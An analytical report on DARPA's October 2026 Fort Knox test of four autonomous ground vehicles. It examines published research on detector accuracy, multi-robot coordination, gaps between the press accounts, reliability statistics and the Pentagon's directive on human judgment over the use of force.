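Published accounts of the Fort Knox test do not name the software that marked possible targets or the software that coordinated the four vehicles. Driving software of the kind RACER produced does neither job. Training a network to distinguish rocks from bushes to protect the wheels does not teach it to distinguish tanks from tractors. Researchers have published work on both problems and measured how often the usual methods fail.

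### How a detector marks an object

Engineers build a detector by training a neural network on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. Given a new image, the network produces its own boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means a closer match to the training examples. The score is not a reliable probability, especially on unfamiliar images, so boxes that score 0.8 may be wrong much more than one time in five.

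An engineer then chooses a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose a set of images shows four tanks, and the detector returns five boxes: tanks at 0.9 and 0.8, a bush at 0.6, a tank at 0.5 and another bush at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the software reports two tanks and no bushes. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds a third tank but also a bush. No threshold will recover the fourth tank, because the detector never put a box around it.

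Researchers usually combine the results for all thresholds into one number, the average precision. They go down the list of boxes from the highest score, and at each real tank they note what share of the boxes so far are correct. They then average these shares over all the real tanks, counting a missed tank as zero. In the example the average is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 69%, although the detector found 75% of the tanks. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, often by at least 50%, measured as in the TerrainNet tests. A stricter version averages the results for required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

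### Camouflage and small targets

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a detector on ground-level photographs of military vehicles. They trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. On the stricter measure, it scored 86.6% on other uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8% on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches lowered the score most, to 54.1%, and nets to 60.4%, because both break up a vehicle's outline.

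Most of these photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, so the drop reflects worse identification more than worse detection. The seven types in the camouflage test included the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, so a wrong label could identify a friendly tank as an enemy one.

The team recovered some of the loss by using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to training photographs. When these images made up a quarter of the training set, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9%, with no loss on uncamouflaged ones. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6%, so part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, even when the covering was unrealistic. The generator did badly with multi-spectral camouflage, which armies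 use against several kinds of sensor, until the team tuned it on 14 real examples. An army could therefore prepare for a new kind of camouflage once it had a handful of photographs of it.

A developer without military images might start with a detector trained on everyday ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of such detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The scenes included snow, rain and trees that partly hid the objects. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, not identify a vehicle's type or which side it belonged to. The best average precision was 29.3%, even under the easier scoring rule, which requires a detector's box to overlap the true one by only 50%.

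Detectors did much worse on small objects than on large ones. On the stricter measure, the best detector scored 58.9% on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels, while the best score on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels was 8.1%. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5% to 27.1% but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9% to 18.9%.

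Some of these failures would matter little to a soldier. The people who labelled the frames included the gun barrel when they drew a box around a tank, but the detectors often left it out, so the scoring could count a correctly located tank as a miss. Even so, Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

The size problem applies to a robot scout. The simulated strike at Fort Knox was at a range of roughly 300 yards. At that distance, a tank seven metres long would be about 14 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 60-degree view. With a 10-degree view, the tank would be about 93 pixels wide, but the camera would have to take at least six pictures to cover the same ground. A sensor with more pixels eases this trade-off between detail and coverage, but each picture takes more computing to process.

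### Thermal and radar images

A thermal camera works in the dark and can reveal a warm engine under a net. But *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists several obstacles to detection over land, including changing vegetation, complicated groups of buildings, and backgrounds that resemble the target. A vehicle's temperature also depends on how recently it was running and how long it has stood in the sun.

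Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured how well a thermal detector works outside its training conditions. They trained it to find vehicles of any type in three public collections of drone images. It scored 63.3% on new images from those collections and 50.8% on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint. On a fifth, filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up, it scored 25.6%.

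Adding real thermal images from the two new collections to the training data raised the last two scores to 67.5% and 52.3%. For the low-flying drone, this took about a thousand images. When the team instead used colour photographs from the new collections, some converted to grey and some to artificial thermal images, the best scores were 62.4% and 41.6%. So a detector can improve considerably by learning the local scenery and viewpoint, even without local thermal images.

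Radar can produce images through cloud and at night, but the images look little like photographs, and a vehicle's appearance in them changes with the angle of the radar. Recent networks score about 99% on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle that researchers have long used to test recognition. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a network on the remaining border of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images shared surroundings, so the network could learn which patch of ground went with which vehicle.

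Shaya then used a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle to test recognition on unfamiliar ground. A network that scored 96.8% on scenes used in its training scored 22.8% on new ones. Showing it only the vehicle raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar background explained some of the drop, but most of it remained. When the training images all came from a single downward radar angle, accuracy also fell as the test angle moved away from it, from 58% at a difference of 15 degrees to 26% at 45 degrees.

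An incomplete library caused a different error. In one test, the network had training images from the angle being tested for most vehicle types but not for a few. It recognised those few types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images from that angle for any type, because it misidentified most of them as better-covered types. An army's library is likely to have the same gap, with many images of familiar vehicles and few of an enemy's newest ones.

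*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar work, also stresses that recognition is sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes similar losses in aerial photographs to changes in lighting, road networks and types of vehicle. The drop varies greatly from test to test, so none of these figures predicts the error rate at Fort Knox. Software trained on images from the test range would be likely to score nearer the higher figures there and do worse in another country.

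### Using satellite images to choose where to look

The use of a satellite image at Fort Knox is an example of what soldiers call cueing, in which one sensor covers a wide area and directs another to a small part of it. The satellite image only has to show a place worth a closer look, not identify the target.

Resolution limits what else an image can show. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025), a study of road traffic, describes a detector for images of this resolution. The detector sorts objects only into cars, trucks, other vehicles and everything else, although its training images came with labels for 26 kinds of vehicle.

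With such broad categories, detection can work well. Riad and Ovi (2026), in *SkySeaLand*, report average precision of 84.4% to 88.2% at the 50% overlap for detectors that marked aeroplanes, boats, cars and ships in high-resolution satellite images. They warn that detail disappears when software shrinks a wide image to the small square that most detectors accept. Shrinking an image from 3,840 pixels across to 640 reduces a car 15 pixels long to two or three pixels. Cutting the image into tiles avoids this, but the software then has many more images to process.

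The satellite image is also out of date by the time a vehicle acts on it. In half an hour, a tank driving at 20 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. Cueing therefore suits parked vehicles, dug-in positions and supply sites better than a moving column. A ground vehicle provides a current view from close by, but only of the ground within its line of sight.

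### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if targets are rare. In an invented example, the vehicles pass 1,000 objects, such as bushes, rocks, tractors and sheds, and 10 of them are targets. If the detector marks 90% of the targets and 2% of everything else, it marks 9 targets and about 20 other objects, so less than a third of its alarms are real.

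If a fraction *p* of the objects are targets, and the detector marks a fraction *d* of the targets and a fraction *f* of the other objects, the share of marked objects that are targets is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table compares the example with three variations, which also use invented numbers.

| Situation | Objects | Targets | Share of targets marked | Share of other objects marked | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
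|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Higher threshold | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 59% |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 5% | 6 | 50 | 11% |
| Search limited by a satellite image | 100 | 8 | 90% | 2% | 7 | 2 | 80% |

The higher threshold makes the alarms more trustworthy, but the vehicles miss three targets instead of one. The satellite image improves the result without any change to the detector, because it narrows the search to an area where targets make up 8% of the objects instead of 1%. But two targets lie outside that area, so the vehicles never look for them.

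A second look can remove many of the remaining false alarms. Suppose a drone inspected each of the 29 marked objects in the original example, and its detector had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently. About 8 correct alarms and, on average, less than half a false one would remain. But two detectors trained on the same images are likely to share mistakes, such as marking the same bush as a tank.

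The published average precision scores cannot directly replace the invented rates, because they combine many thresholds and depend on how many confusing objects the test images contain. To estimate how many false alarms an operator would face, an army would need the number per hour or per kilometre at the threshold it planned to use. The operator can reject false alarms, provided that frequent ones do not make the checks careless, but cannot correct a missed target this way because it produces no alarm.

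### Sharing tasks among vehicles

A person or a program also has to decide which vehicle goes where. One simple method is an auction. Each vehicle calculates a bid for a task, such as its driving time to a hilltop, and the lowest bidder gets the task. This works well if the tasks are independent, as when four vehicles search four separate fields.

Planning for each vehicle separately works less well when vehicles protect one another. In overwatch, one vehicle stops where it can observe a stretch of ground while another crosses it. The first vehicle's position makes the crossing safer, so neither vehicle can judge its own plan without knowing the other's. Checking every combination of positions soon becomes impossible, because ten robots that can each be in any of 50 places have almost 100 quadrillion possible arrangements.

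Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland and the Army Research Laboratory have developed a planner for teams of robots that must reach a goal quickly while limiting the risk that an enemy observer will notice them. *Stratified Topological Autonomy for Long-Range Coordination (STALC)* (Duggan, Goertz and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner, which uses a height map, a map of obstacles and an estimate of where the observers are likely to be.

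The software first calculates how exposed each square of ground is. It picks many possible observer positions from the estimate, works out the share of them from which each square is in view, and reduces that share as distance increases. If a square is in view from 60 of 100 positions and is 250 metres from the observers, and the maximum effective distance is 1,000 metres, its visibility is 0.6 × (1 − 250/1,000), or 0.45.

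Next, the software groups squares with low visibility into patches of cover and reduces the map to a graph, with the patches as nodes and the usable routes between them as edges. Each route's weight is the sum of −ln(1 − *P*) over its squares, where *P* is a square's visibility. For three squares with visibilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is about 0.90, equivalent to a 40% chance of crossing all three unnoticed. This treats the squares as independent, which probably exaggerates the risk on open ground, since an observer who misses a robot on one square may miss it on the next for the same reason.

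The software also calculates how much of each route a robot could watch from each patch, and lowers the cost of a route while a teammate is watching it. It can lower the cost further for robots that travel together. An optimisation program then searches for the plan with the lowest total cost.

Duggan and colleagues made this search much smaller by having the program count the robots in each place at each step instead of tracking each robot individually. With 50 places, 10 steps and 10 robots, this takes 500 main variables instead of 5,000, and adding robots does not increase that number. A separate routine then assigns individual robots to the routes. In simulated comparisons with up to 200 robots, a simplified version of the program found the best plan in under five seconds. The full version, with ten robots on four example maps, averaged between 0.08 and 3.7 seconds.

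In one simulation, ten robots had to get at least one robot to a place where it could observe the enemy. When the planner gave no credit for mutual protection, one robot took the best-scoring route and the rest stayed behind. When it gave credit for overwatch, other robots first moved to positions from which they could watch that robot's route.

### Field tests and the laboratory's demonstration

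The team tested outdoors with Clearpath Warthog robots, two in a forest and three in an urban area. MPPI, a sampling planner, chose the steering, and TerrainNet mapped nearby obstacles, as in the University of Washington's RACER work. The researchers placed a camera where the observer was supposed to be to check when the robots were in view.

The score for the forest runs was the sum of the shares of each robot's route that it spent in cover, in formation with a teammate, and under a teammate's watch, so the maximum was 3. Two robots that crossed one stretch in formation scored 1.78, two that took turns watching each other there scored 1.65, and a single robot scored 0.85. Formation scored higher because the terrain blocked much of the watching robot's view.

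The single robot could earn points only for cover, so its score means the observer's camera could not see it for about 85% of the route. That is good evidence that the visibility map works. The higher scores for pairs are weaker evidence, because the formula awards points for travelling together whether or not two robots are harder for an enemy to detect than one. The planner also had its map and the likely observer positions in advance, and the fixed camera did not search for the robots.

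Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* later described a demonstration that was closer to a real mission. The robots began with limited information about the terrain and possible threats, and had to update their plans as they learned more. Duggan and colleagues had listed updating the visibility map during a mission as future work. The robots reached their target location without opposing forces detecting them. In a second phase, robots patrolled an area and assessed battle damage, using AI software that picked out relevant details of a scene and produced reports with little human help.

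This result supports the planner's basic purpose, but Johns Hopkins APL doesn't give the date, place, number of robots or number of attempts, or describe how the opposing forces searched. The description could fit one successful run against a few observers or repeated success against soldiers with drones and thermal cameras, which would be much stronger evidence. Johns Hopkins APL acknowledges on a related page, *Tactical Behaviors for Autonomous Maneuver*, that coordinating several robots "remains a hard problem in robotics".

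### When radio links fail

This kind of coordination depends on radio. In STALC, robots in a group share their positions and planned paths, and each follower aims for a point a set distance behind the planned position of the robot ahead. If the link fails, the follower has only old information, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it should stop, continue to the next patch of cover, or return to where it last had contact.

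Overwatch is especially sensitive to a lost link, because a robot should not cross open ground until its teammate is in position. If no message confirms that the teammate is ready, the robot can wait, which may stall the whole team, or leave at an agreed time and risk crossing with nobody watching. The forest and urban experiments varied the observers' positions and the value of overwatch, but not the quality of the radio links. The Army Research Laboratory lists resilience to disruptions and failures among the goals of its research programme on robot teams, so it treats this resilience as an unsolved problem.

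A robot can also relay communications. The U.S. Army's *New autonomous robot extends communication beyond line-of-sight* (2015) describes a demonstration with two robots in New Jersey, which was also meant to let one soldier use several machines. But a relay takes up one vehicle in a team of four. The planner favours hidden ground, which may make relays more necessary, because a ridge that hides a robot from the enemy can also block communication with its operator.

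A vehicle with its own driving software can continue along its route and keep looking for targets if it loses its link to the operator. But if a person must approve every attack, as at Fort Knox, the vehicle has to hold its fire until the link returns.

### Coordinated movement and coordinated attack

The work at APL and the Army Research Laboratory supports coordinated movement by small teams of robots, at least where they have a map and some idea of the enemy's position. This involves much more than sending each vehicle to its own waypoint. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*, programme manager Udam Silva says Army robots must consider factors including cover, concealment and formation.

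To attack together, a team must also decide which vehicle engages which target, keep its own vehicles and nearby people out of the line of fire, time the shots and find out whether they worked. STALC accounts for time, exposure and mutual protection, but not weapons. The Warthogs on overwatch only watched through cameras, whereas soldiers on overwatch are normally ready to shoot at anything that threatens the group they are covering. APL's work on damage assessment covers only what happens after an attack.

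The second cycle of the Army Research Laboratory's programme focuses on how a team should decide what to do as it makes contact with an enemy position, according to the laboratory. Researchers are to test their methods in simulation, and may assume that robots will take more risks than soldiers to gather information about what they have encountered.

Armies can also coordinate an attack by robots without using software to do it. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes, ground vehicles and existing missile systems. Officers can assign targets and time such strikes by radio, as they do for crewed weapons, so a coordinated strike is not in itself evidence that software coordinated it. The same caution applies to Fort Knox, where the vehicles "coordinated a simulated attack" (Campbell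 and Slayton) but the operator controlled the firing.

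## The Fort Knox test of 15 October 2026

US European Command wanted to explore whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces without exposing soldiers. Scouts usually find an enemy by advancing until one side sees the other. If the enemy sees them first, they may learn where it is by being shot at. According to 商傳媒, the purpose also included early warning and decision support.

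The command was exploring an idea rather than choosing a product. Jason Gregory, speaking for DARPA, told Campbell and Slayton that the agency had looked at how a unit could use such vehicles in Europe "to discover potential operational value and relevant technical challenges". A test with that aim doesn't need a pass mark, and the press accounts mention none.

DARPA held the test on Fort Knox's St. Vith Range. Campbell and Slayton report that Fort Knox was chosen partly because its terrain could simulate conditions that American forces might meet in Europe. The land is rolling, so a vehicle has to climb to see what lies beyond the next rise. The range still differs from a European battlefield because its staff keep bystanders away and know where the targets are.

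### From the satellite image to the rocket strike

The operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the robots to investigate. At first, only one of the four vehicles moved, climbing a hill and scanning the ground around it. When its software marked a potential target halfway up, the vehicle stopped abruptly and waited for instructions.

Two of the waiting vehicles then drove forward to support it. 商傳媒 describes their role as giving cover. The operator decided to attack, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

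Sending one vehicle first follows US Army doctrine, which advises commanders to make contact with the smallest force they can. An ambush then catches only a few soldiers, or none if that force is one uncrewed vehicle, and the rest of the unit remains free to respond.

Stopping gave the operator a steadier picture and time to look before the vehicle went any closer. But a vehicle with a view of a target is usually visible from the target too. If the 300 yards were the distance between the lead vehicle and a real tank, the tank's crew could have destroyed the vehicle within seconds of noticing it. None of the press accounts says how long the operator took to decide, which matters because the vehicle could be exposed during that time.

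The fourth vehicle's role is also unclear, since the described sequence has one vehicle leading and two giving support. The fourth may have carried the rocket launcher, relayed radio signals or stayed in reserve. Tom's Hardware quotes DARPA's statement that the four vehicles "worked as a team", but the statement doesn't specify what the fourth did.

The test covered only a small part of a real scouting mission. The robot scouts that DARPA envisaged in January would go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory, more than 40 times the distance to the target at Fort Knox. They would first have to cross that ground unnoticed and keep a radio link to the operator. Press accounts of the test describe what happened once the vehicles were close to the enemy, but not how far they had driven to get there.

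### The drone and the other payloads

The lead vehicle carried a small drone that, according to 商傳媒, could inspect a target or carry a munition. Campbell and Slayton describe an explosive drone that the operator could send against a target after looking at what the vehicles had detected.

A drone sent to inspect can look over a crest that blocks the vehicle's camera and view an object from above, which may reveal that a supposed tank is a tractor. If it finds nothing, the operator can bring it back. An explosive drone lets the vehicle attack soon after a detection, without waiting for artillery, but the operator can't undo the attack. An army might want to inspect with one drone before attacking with another.

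The accounts describe the drone as an option, and there is no report that it took off. The attack that ended the test used a simulated rocket.

A photograph caption in Campbell and Slayton's article lists "sensing, kinetic, and non-kinetic payloads" on the vehicles. Kinetic payloads do physical damage, usually by impact or explosion, while non-kinetic ones affect the enemy in other ways, such as jamming its radios. The caption doesn't identify the equipment, so it is unclear whether the vehicles had a working jammer, a dummy or something else.

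Tom's Hardware describes the vehicles as highly modular, meaning that soldiers can fit them with many kinds of equipment. Keeping the driving software separate from the mission equipment lets an army use one type of vehicle as a scout, a jammer or a weapon carrier. The army still has to check that the vehicle drives safely with each load, as engineers did with the trailer at Fort Hood.

### What the machines did and what the operator did

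Gregory told reporters that the robots did all the moving and detecting by themselves, but would not fire until a human gave the order. He said they sent everything they detected to the operator, who decided how to respond. The table shows how the work was divided in each part of the test.

| Task | Done by | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to search | Person | The operator used a satellite image; who or what found the threat in the image is not reported |
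| Driving | Machine | The vehicles followed the operator's task without a driver |
| Searching the ground | Machine | The lead vehicle scanned the terrain as it climbed |
| Detecting a possible target | Machine | The software used is not reported |
| Stopping | Machine | The lead vehicle stopped without an order |
| Confirming what the object was | Person, at least in part | The operator could review the find; whether software suggested a type of target is not reported |
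| Ordering two vehicles forward | Not reported | The operator or the software could have done this |
| Supporting the lead vehicle | Machine | The two vehicles drove themselves; whether they aimed anything is not reported |
| Approving the attack | Person | The operator had to approve any engagement |
| Aiming | Not reported | |
| Firing | Person | The operator controlled the launch |
| Checking the result | Not reported | |

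The most important unknown for judging the teamwork is whether the software or the operator ordered two vehicles forward. If the software did, the vehicles reacted as a group to something one of them had found, which is the kind of coordination that researchers at Johns Hopkins and the Army Research Laboratory are trying to develop. If the operator did, a person handled the coordination and the vehicles only had to drive to new positions. 商傳媒 writes that the lead vehicle stopped to wait for instructions, and Gregory said the operator decided how to respond to a detection. Both details make an order from the operator more likely, but they don't rule out the software carrying out a plan by itself.

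One operator supervised all four vehicles, according to the photograph caption. The Army had hoped for about this ratio when it planned the Robotic Combat Vehicle. But the four vehicles never all move at once in the sequence described, and there is only one possible target. An operator would have much more to do if all four were moving and each reported several suspicious objects. So the test is better evidence that one person can supervise such a team during a quiet search than during a battle.

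### Disagreements between the accounts

The accounts differ on who ran the test, who asked for it, whether anyone fired a real weapon and what Gregory's job is. They are also less independent than they look. 商傳媒 compiled its report from foreign coverage, Tom's Hardware relied on a DARPA blog post and video, and Campbell and Slayton interviewed Gregory. The details they share may all come from the same DARPA information.

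Campbell and Slayton's article gives better grounds for crediting the test to DARPA than to the Army, which the headline names. The vehicles came from a DARPA programme, and a DARPA official explained the purpose. 商傳媒 also names DARPA as the agency that carried out the test. The Army's clearest contribution was the site. None of the accounts identifies the operator as a soldier, a contractor or a DARPA employee, although this would affect how much readers can infer from the test about ordinary users.

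The request for the test almost certainly came from US European Command, an American headquarters. Two of the three accounts name the command, and Gregory used its abbreviation when he described the aim. Tom's Hardware writes that "European allies" requested the test, but it probably misread the word "European". Allied armies may be interested in the results, but there is no sign that they asked for them.

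Another caption in Campbell and Slayton's article uses the phrase "live fire exercise", while the text describes a simulated rocket strike. In military usage, live fire means using real ammunition. Both descriptions would be correct if the operator launched a real training rocket with an inert warhead. Alternatively, the command may have started only a computer simulation, and the caption writer may have used the usual name for an event on a firing range.

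The difference affects what the reported hit shows. If a training rocket flew 300 yards and struck its target, that is some evidence that the launcher and its aiming system work. If the shot was simulated, software determined whether the rocket hit, so the hit is no evidence about aim. None of the accounts describes a rocket with an explosive warhead, so the test did not show the vehicles destroying anything.

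Campbell and Slayton call Gregory "deputy program manager" in their text but "technical advisor" in their caption, as does 商傳媒. He may have held both positions, or one source may have copied an error from another. In either position, he was describing his own agency's work.

The Tom's Hardware headline also says that the vehicles "detected, tracked, and engaged simulated threats". Tracking means following an object from one image to the next, which is easy if the object stands still, and the accounts mention no moving target. According to the article, an operator controlled any attack, though "engaged" could suggest that the vehicles attacked on their own initiative.

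### DARPA's claim of a first

Armies have used satellite images to direct ground forces for decades, and the US Army had tried automating much of the process before this test. DARPA titled its video "First-ever space-to-tactical ground autonomy experiment of its kind", which 商傳媒 wrongly broadened into a claim that the test was the first attempt to connect satellite images to tactical action on the ground.

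Scientific Systems, an American company that makes software for teams of drones, has described demonstrations for the Army that used Capella's radar satellites. It held three, one of them at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona during Project Convergence 2022, an Army experiment. Software recognised targets in data from satellites and aircraft. Some of that software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find objects in images with machine learning. Defense Advancement's *Scientific Systems’ Software Autonomously Demonstrates Space & Air Assets* reports that a soldier on foot used a tablet to ask for the location of every vehicle in part of a map, and received accurate answers in a fraction of the usual time.

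The company was describing its own product, so its judgment of the speed deserves some caution. But the demonstrations show that satellites, target recognition and a soldier on the ground had worked together about four years before the Fort Knox test. DARPA's narrower claim can still be true, because the demonstrations involved drones and a person with a tablet, whereas at Fort Knox ground vehicles went to look.

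How technically new this was depends on whether software or the operator used the satellite image to decide where the vehicles went. Campbell and Slayton write that satellite imagery guided the lead vehicle, which could mean that software took a location from the image and planned a search around it. According to 商傳媒, the operator received the image and sent the team. If the operator looked at the image and picked a destination, the vehicles needed only a point on a map from it. The heavy RACER vehicle could already drive between such points at Fort Hood a year earlier.

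The age of the image also matters, because a moving target may be gone before a vehicle arrives. A link that delivered a new image within minutes would be more useful but harder to build. The accounts don't report when the satellite took the image or whether the testers prepared it in advance.

The combination is probably more of an advance than the satellite link alone. Gregory said the team had spent about five years on the driving software. At Fort Knox the vehicles also had to detect possible targets, report them and act as part of a team with weapons under an operator's control. Connecting these parts is difficult even if each works on its own, because a delay or error in one can disrupt the next. For example, detection software that needs a steady picture may fail on a vehicle bouncing up a hill.

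### What the accounts leave out

The reports describe a single sequence that went well. They leave out most of the information that an army would need to estimate how the vehicles would perform next time:

- They do not give the number of runs. The published sequence could be the only attempt, the last of many rehearsals or the best of several.
- They mention no false alarms or missed targets, and do not say how many decoys or harmless objects stood on the range. If there was only one vehicle-shaped object on the hill, the detector had an easy job.
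- They do not report whether anyone had to stop a vehicle, take over its steering or restart its software.
- They do not mention jamming of GPS or radio, although a lost radio link would keep the operator from approving an attack.
- They do not describe any moving targets. A moving vehicle is easier to notice against a still background, but it may disappear behind trees before the operator has decided.
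- They do not mention actors or dummies playing civilians, so there is no evidence of how the software or the operator would handle people near a target.

The journalists may be responsible for some of these omissions, since a popular article has little room for a table of error rates. DARPA may have recorded all of this for European Command. Early experiments also normally leave out jamming and civilians, because engineers first need to know that the basic system works. But readers can't assume that the system did well in areas where DARPA has published no results.

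DARPA also has a reason to publicise its successes, because it develops technology for other parts of the military to adopt. When RACER was about halfway through, AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the agency was already talking to Army and Marine Corps officials about transferring the technology to a "program of record", a purchase programme with its own funding. The candidates included the Army's next-generation combat vehicles and a Marine Corps system for firing anti-ship missiles from land. A smooth demonstration helps with such talks, even if the vehicles failed in rehearsal.

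### What one successful run can prove

Gregory summarized the test by saying "We showed what's possible". A team of vehicles only has to search a hill, report a target and support an attack once to support that claim, at least for that hill and that day. Learning how often the vehicles would fail takes many more runs.

Suppose the vehicles fail on a fraction *p* of their runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that they complete *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, for example, they have a 35% chance of completing ten runs in a row, so ten successes would not be surprising. To find a failure rate that the successes do make implausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

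(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Under this result, known as the rule of three, *n* runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a perfect record would occur at most one time in 20.

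| Runs, all successful | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few runs for the rule |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single successful run therefore rules out only failure rates above 95%. A team that failed on half its runs would have a 50% chance of succeeding with one attempt on the day of the test, and an 88% chance of having at least one success to show the press if it made three attempts.

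A single success also gives little information about how reliable each part of the system is. Suppose the test consisted of five steps, from driving up the hill to hitting the target, and each step failed independently one time in five. The whole sequence would still succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). For the sequence to succeed on 99% of runs, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

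Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 475 runs in total to bring it back to 1%. DARPA (2022) counted more than 40 runs in RACER's first experiment, and DARPA (2023) counted more than 55 in the third. Even if all 55 had succeeded, the upper limit would be about 5%. DARPA did not claim that all the runs succeeded, and the runs tested only driving.

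At the pace of the third experiment, 300 runs would take roughly 134 hours on the course, which is long but feasible for a programme with a dozen vehicles. Runs like the one at Fort Knox would take more preparation, because staff would have to move the targets each time. Engineers can run thousands of simulations in the meantime, but these measure the real failure rate only as well as the simulated grass, mud and camera images match real ones.

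The rule of three also applies to time and distance. If the vehicles searched for *T* hours without a false alarm, the rate is probably below about 3/*T* per hour. Two hours without a false alarm would suggest a rate below about 1.5 per hour, which could still mean a dozen or more in a ten-hour day. An army would have to count each kind of failure separately, because a crash, a missed target and an attack on the wrong object have very different consequences. A commander might accept a scout that breaks down on 5% of its missions, but not one that leads to an attack on friendly troops that often.

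More runs help only if they resemble the missions the army has in mind. If a team climbed the same hill towards the same target 300 times, it would show that the system was reliable on that hill. The system could still fail whenever there was snow, a net over the target or a village in the background, as the recognition tests with camouflage and unfamiliar scenery suggest. Four vehicles running the same software aren't four independent tests either, because they are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

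The rule therefore shows that the Fort Knox vehicles' success on 15 October is compatible with almost any failure rate. The vehicles may be very reliable, but confidence in them has to come from other evidence, such as the hundreds of miles that RACER's vehicles drove in earlier experiments. That evidence is fairly strong for driving, but DARPA has published little beyond this test on finding targets and working as a team.

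### The trial planned for December

DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to collect soldiers' feedback on using the system. 商傳媒 reported the plan without giving the location or the number of soldiers who would take part. It also reported that DARPA is considering other jobs for such vehicles, including carrying food and ammunition and evacuating casualties.

Soldiers can tell, as DARPA's engineers can't, whether a warning arrives early enough to be useful, whether the screen shows enough to judge a target, and whether looking after four vehicles distracts them from their own safety. They may also use the vehicles in ways the designers did not expect, such as sending all four forward at once. The soldier who quickly learned RACER's controls at Fort Hood was directing only one vehicle.

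Favourable comments would be weak evidence of reliability, however, because soldiers who use the vehicles for only a few days will see few of the rare failures. DARPA could learn much more from the same trial by hiding some targets from the soldiers and the engineers, adding decoys, and recording every alarm and intervention. Even 30 such runs would begin to distinguish a system that works nine times out of ten from one that works half the time.

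## The US rule on human judgment and the talks on international rules

Pentagon policy did not require DARPA to have a person approve the rocket strike at Fort Knox. Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits a weapon to choose and attack targets on its own, but in most cases senior officials must review the weapon first. The operator's approval determined the system's category under the directive, and therefore how much scrutiny it would face before troops could use it in a war.

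### The directive from 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued the directive on 21 November 2012. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for it, said it was in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapons, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. A 2017 change updated only titles and references.

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the original drafting group, presents it in an annotated edition as the first major update. But Horowitz told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years anyway, as Breaking Defense reported. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the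 substance also changed little, but the new version is clearer about which weapons need extra scrutiny.

A larger change may come from *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. As far as press coverage shows, no new version had become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

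### Where the directive draws the line

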